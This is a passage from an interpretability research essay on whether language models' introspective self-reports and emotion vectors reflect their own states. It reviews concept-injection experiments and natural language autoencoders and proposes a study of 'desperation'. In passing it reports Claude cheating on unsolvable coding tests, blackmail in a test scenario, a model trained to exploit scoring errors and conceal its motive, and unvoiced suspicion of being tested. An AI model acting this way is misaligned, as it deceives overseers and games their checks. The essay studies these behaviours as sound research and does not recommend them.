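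The last condition rules out some evidence that may seem convincing. If researchers make a model more likely to say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it has not necessarily recognised anything about itself. The steering experiment with "I feel" has the same weakness, because the "desperate" vector made the word "desperate" more likely there, as it would in many sentences.

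Lindsey therefore asked models a question whose answer a pull towards a word wouldn't directly produce. To get a vector for a concept, he took a model's activity while it was asked to talk about a word and subtracted its average activity for other words. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activity, added the vector on some trials, and asked whether the model detected a thought and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make the models say yes to unrelated questions whose usual answer is no.

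A second experiment did not depend on telling the model about injections. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he had added the vector for "bread" to the model's activity before the word appeared, it more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason. Adding the vector afterwards had no such effect. The model therefore seems to check its output against a record of what it was going to say, which is a narrow form of self-monitoring.

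These results show that some reports depend on internal states, but they don't validate reports of emotion. In a few trials the model described an emotional reaction to the injection, but Lindsey notes that the experiment can't show whether such descriptions have any basis. He also leaves open whether models associate states with the Assistant in particular rather than with the user or anyone else in the text.

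In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54 percent of coherent replies, depending on the layer, and never reported one in the 30 trials without an injection. But it named the right concept in at most 14 percent. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" three times out of four.

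They also gave Qwen and Llama a control that bears directly on self-report. While steering each model, they showed it a transcript in which a researcher asks a fictional model about injected thoughts, then asked it whether the fictional model had received one. The transcript contains no evidence either way, so the steered model should have no reason to say yes. At many layers, it said yes about as often as when asked about itself.

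At those layers, a "yes" is poor evidence that the model has noticed anything about itself. The steering seems to have made it more likely to agree that an injection has happened, whichever model the question is about. The absence of false alarms without steering doesn't rule this out, because an unsteered model answers "no" about both itself and the fictional model. The useful measure is the difference between the two rates under steering. If a steered model reported an injection in itself 40 percent of the time and in the fictional model 35 percent of the time (again, invented numbers), at most five percentage points would be evidence of self-knowledge.

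At other layers, the model reported injections into itself clearly more often than injections into the fictional model. Lederman and Mahowald first took this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state, but they have since lost confidence in this. The prompt about the fictional model was much longer, and an equally long prompt about the model itself also reduced reports of injections. With a short prompt about another model, reports about that model became much more common, though often still less common than the model's reports about itself, so some effect specific to the model itself may remain. Even at a layer with a clear gap, steered Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it could feel its hands, and 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

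For emotions, errors about content matter as much. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. When they stopped steering Qwen before its reply began, it reported injections about as often, but if the steering had been at later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less. Qwen's correct guesses also came later in the reply than its wrong ones. This suggests that the steering gradually pushed the right word into the answer. An emotional report produced this way could be right that something was disturbed but wrong about the emotion. The wrong guesses also tended to be more pleasant and less intense than the injected concepts. A model steered towards desperation that says it is working normally may therefore be guessing a pleasant default rather than hiding anything.

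Post-training also affects this ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models detect injections best when they speak as a trained assistant. This fits the idea that the Assistant is the one reporting, but it also means the reports depend on the same training that shaped how the Assistant talks about itself.

Self-report can still serve as one more method in the matrix, provided it comes with the control. After a session of failures with no steering, researchers could ask Claude how desperate it is. They could then show the same log to a fresh copy of Claude as another agent's work and ask how desperate that agent was. If the answers match, Claude's report contains nothing that a reader of the log couldn't infer. If Claude's answers about itself predict its later shortcuts better than its answers about the other agent do, they contain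 some information beyond what the copy inferred from the log.

### Readings in plain language

Story vectors and questions about feelings both start from human emotion words. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced, don't need a list of them. The system consists of two language models, both trained from copies of the one under study. A verbaliser receives the activity $h$ at a single token and writes a few short passages about it. A reconstructor receives only those passages and tries to recover the activity as $\hat h$. Training rewards the pair for increasing

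$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activity. This is 0 if the text is no more helpful than guessing the average and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The systems in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. The verbaliser that Anthropic used on the cover-up sessions, with which Peiris wants to compare emotion readings, is one half of such a system.

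The method could help with two of the premises. If Claude's activity during a long coding session mainly represents a shortage of options, the verbaliser can describe that, even though "short of options" isn't among the 171 emotions. It can also identify who is short of options, whereas a dot product gives only a number.

Human habits of description can still enter through the verbaliser's training. The verbaliser produced nonsense without preparation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a piece of text. The verbaliser therefore starts from Claude's account of what goes on in a language model. It also invents details. After a passage on Korean historical records, it wrongly claimed that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Its claims were more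 often right about general themes than about specifics, and were more reliable when they recurred at several tokens. This is a problem for working out whose desperation it is, because the owner of an emotion may be the kind of detail that the verbaliser gets wrong.

The most useful part of the study for emotion research is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked a state that they couldn't observe. They wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested when it doesn't mention this. They had no record of its suspicions, so they made three changes that should affect suspicion and checked whether the verbaliser's output changed accordingly:

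- They compared tests with real use. References to being tested appeared in 4 percent of ordinary coding transcripts, and in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion.
- They steered the model towards or away from the idea that it was being tested. On the six evaluations where they steered in both directions, the references became more or less frequent as expected.
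- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The references became less frequent or stayed about the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

This is construct validation in practice. It supports a relative measure, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against interpreting a rate of 20 percent as a 20 percent belief. They also show why the blackmail test is an imperfect test for desperation. In one transcript where Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the manager, its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but the verbaliser's output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model regards its own deletion as part of a story, it may have little reason to be desperate.

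They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the systems that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An auditing agent could discover the motive without access to the training data when it used an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network. An autoencoder trained two thirds of the way up, where Sofroniew and colleagues take most of their emotion readings, revealed individual habits but not the motive that connects them.

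Compute is another limit. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each token it explains, so covering the coding session up to its 501,000th token would take about 250 million tokens. Researchers would have to choose a few moments in advance, such as the points where Claude decides what to try next.

### A decisive study

A study to settle the question for one emotion would combine these methods. Desperation is a good choice because its effect on behavior is fairly specific. A desperate person keeps trying and accepts worse and worse means.

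Researchers would choose the vector, the layer and the words at which to take readings, and state their predictions, before they saw any of the new sessions. If they instead tested all 171 vectors at a 5 percent significance level, eight or nine would appear to predict cheating by chance.

One test would try to induce desperation without emotional wording. Claude would work on coding tasks in which the messages contain only test results and the number of attempts left. Researchers would independently vary whether an honest solution exists and how much the result matters to the task Claude has taken on. Running out of options should lead to desperation only if the goal matters. A vector for desperation should therefore rise most when no honest solution exists and the result matters, while a vector for dwindling options should rise whether or not the result matters.

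**Match each session with one about another agent.** A fresh copy of Claude would review an identical log as the work of a different agent, and then do a small task of its own. Because story vectors follow whoever is speaking, the researchers would compare readings on Claude's own words in both cases. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the "desperate" reading rises from 0.020 on solvable tasks to 0.060 on hopeless ones when the work is Claude's, and from 0.020 to 0.045 when it is the other agent's. The part that is specific to the Assistant is

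$$(0.060-0.020)-(0.045-0.020)=0.015,$$

and more than 60 percent of the original rise comes from reading about a hopeless situation, whoever is in it.

The most important control vector would come from stories about calm people who are short of time and options. Adding a vector from stories about desperate people who still have several ways out would let the emotion and the situation vary separately. Random vectors of the same length would show how much any disturbance of that size changes Claude's behaviour.

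**The researchers would remove the direction as well as add it.** In hopeless sessions, they would hold the reading at its usual level for that kind of work, starting only after Claude had read the task. If desperation contributes to cheating, Claude should then cheat less, and doing the same with the control vectors should have less effect. They would need about 120 runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the cheating rate from 30 to 15 percent. When they added the direction, they would use amounts that occur in ordinary sessions.

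Researchers could train two copies of a model to have known dispositions. From rewards alone, one copy would learn to finish a certain kind of task by almost any means, and the other would learn to hand it back unfinished. If the probe measures the model's own states, the "desperate" reading on the same hopeless task should be higher in the first copy, and suppressing the "desperate" vector should make that copy behave more like the second. Training can change what a vector represents, so the researchers would need to rebuild it in each copy and compare it with the original.

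Researchers would also need to repeat the study on tasks other than coding, because lie detectors that did very well on one kind of lie gave reversed readings on another. They could then add rows to the matrix for self-reports, with the third-person control, and for readings from a verbaliser.

Researchers have already done parts of this:

| Part of the study | What exists | What it leaves open |
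|---|---|---|
| Probes fixed beforehand | Sofroniew and colleagues built their vectors from stories, independently of Claude's transcripts | Which emotions and passages to examine, if researchers choose them after seeing the readings |
| States induced without emotional wording | Changes to a Tylenol dose, and coding tests that no honest solution can pass | Whether the reading depends on the goal mattering to the Assistant |
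| Matched scenes about another agent | Dialogues with two speakers in Claude, and Ferrara's insults with different targets in open models | A real setback in the Assistant's own work |
| Non-emotional control vectors | Vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" in Claude Mythos Preview | Calm people who are short of options |
| Removal of the direction | Subtraction of a fixed amount in the blackmail and coding tests | Holding the reading at its normal level |
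| Models with a known disposition | Models trained to hide beliefs and goals, which researchers have studied with lie probes and with the autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Whether story vectors detect a known difference in how models respond to failure |

The control vector would take the least work to add. Building it would require one new prompt and about 1,200 stories, and researchers could test it on the same seven coding tasks as the "desperate" vector before running the rest of the study.
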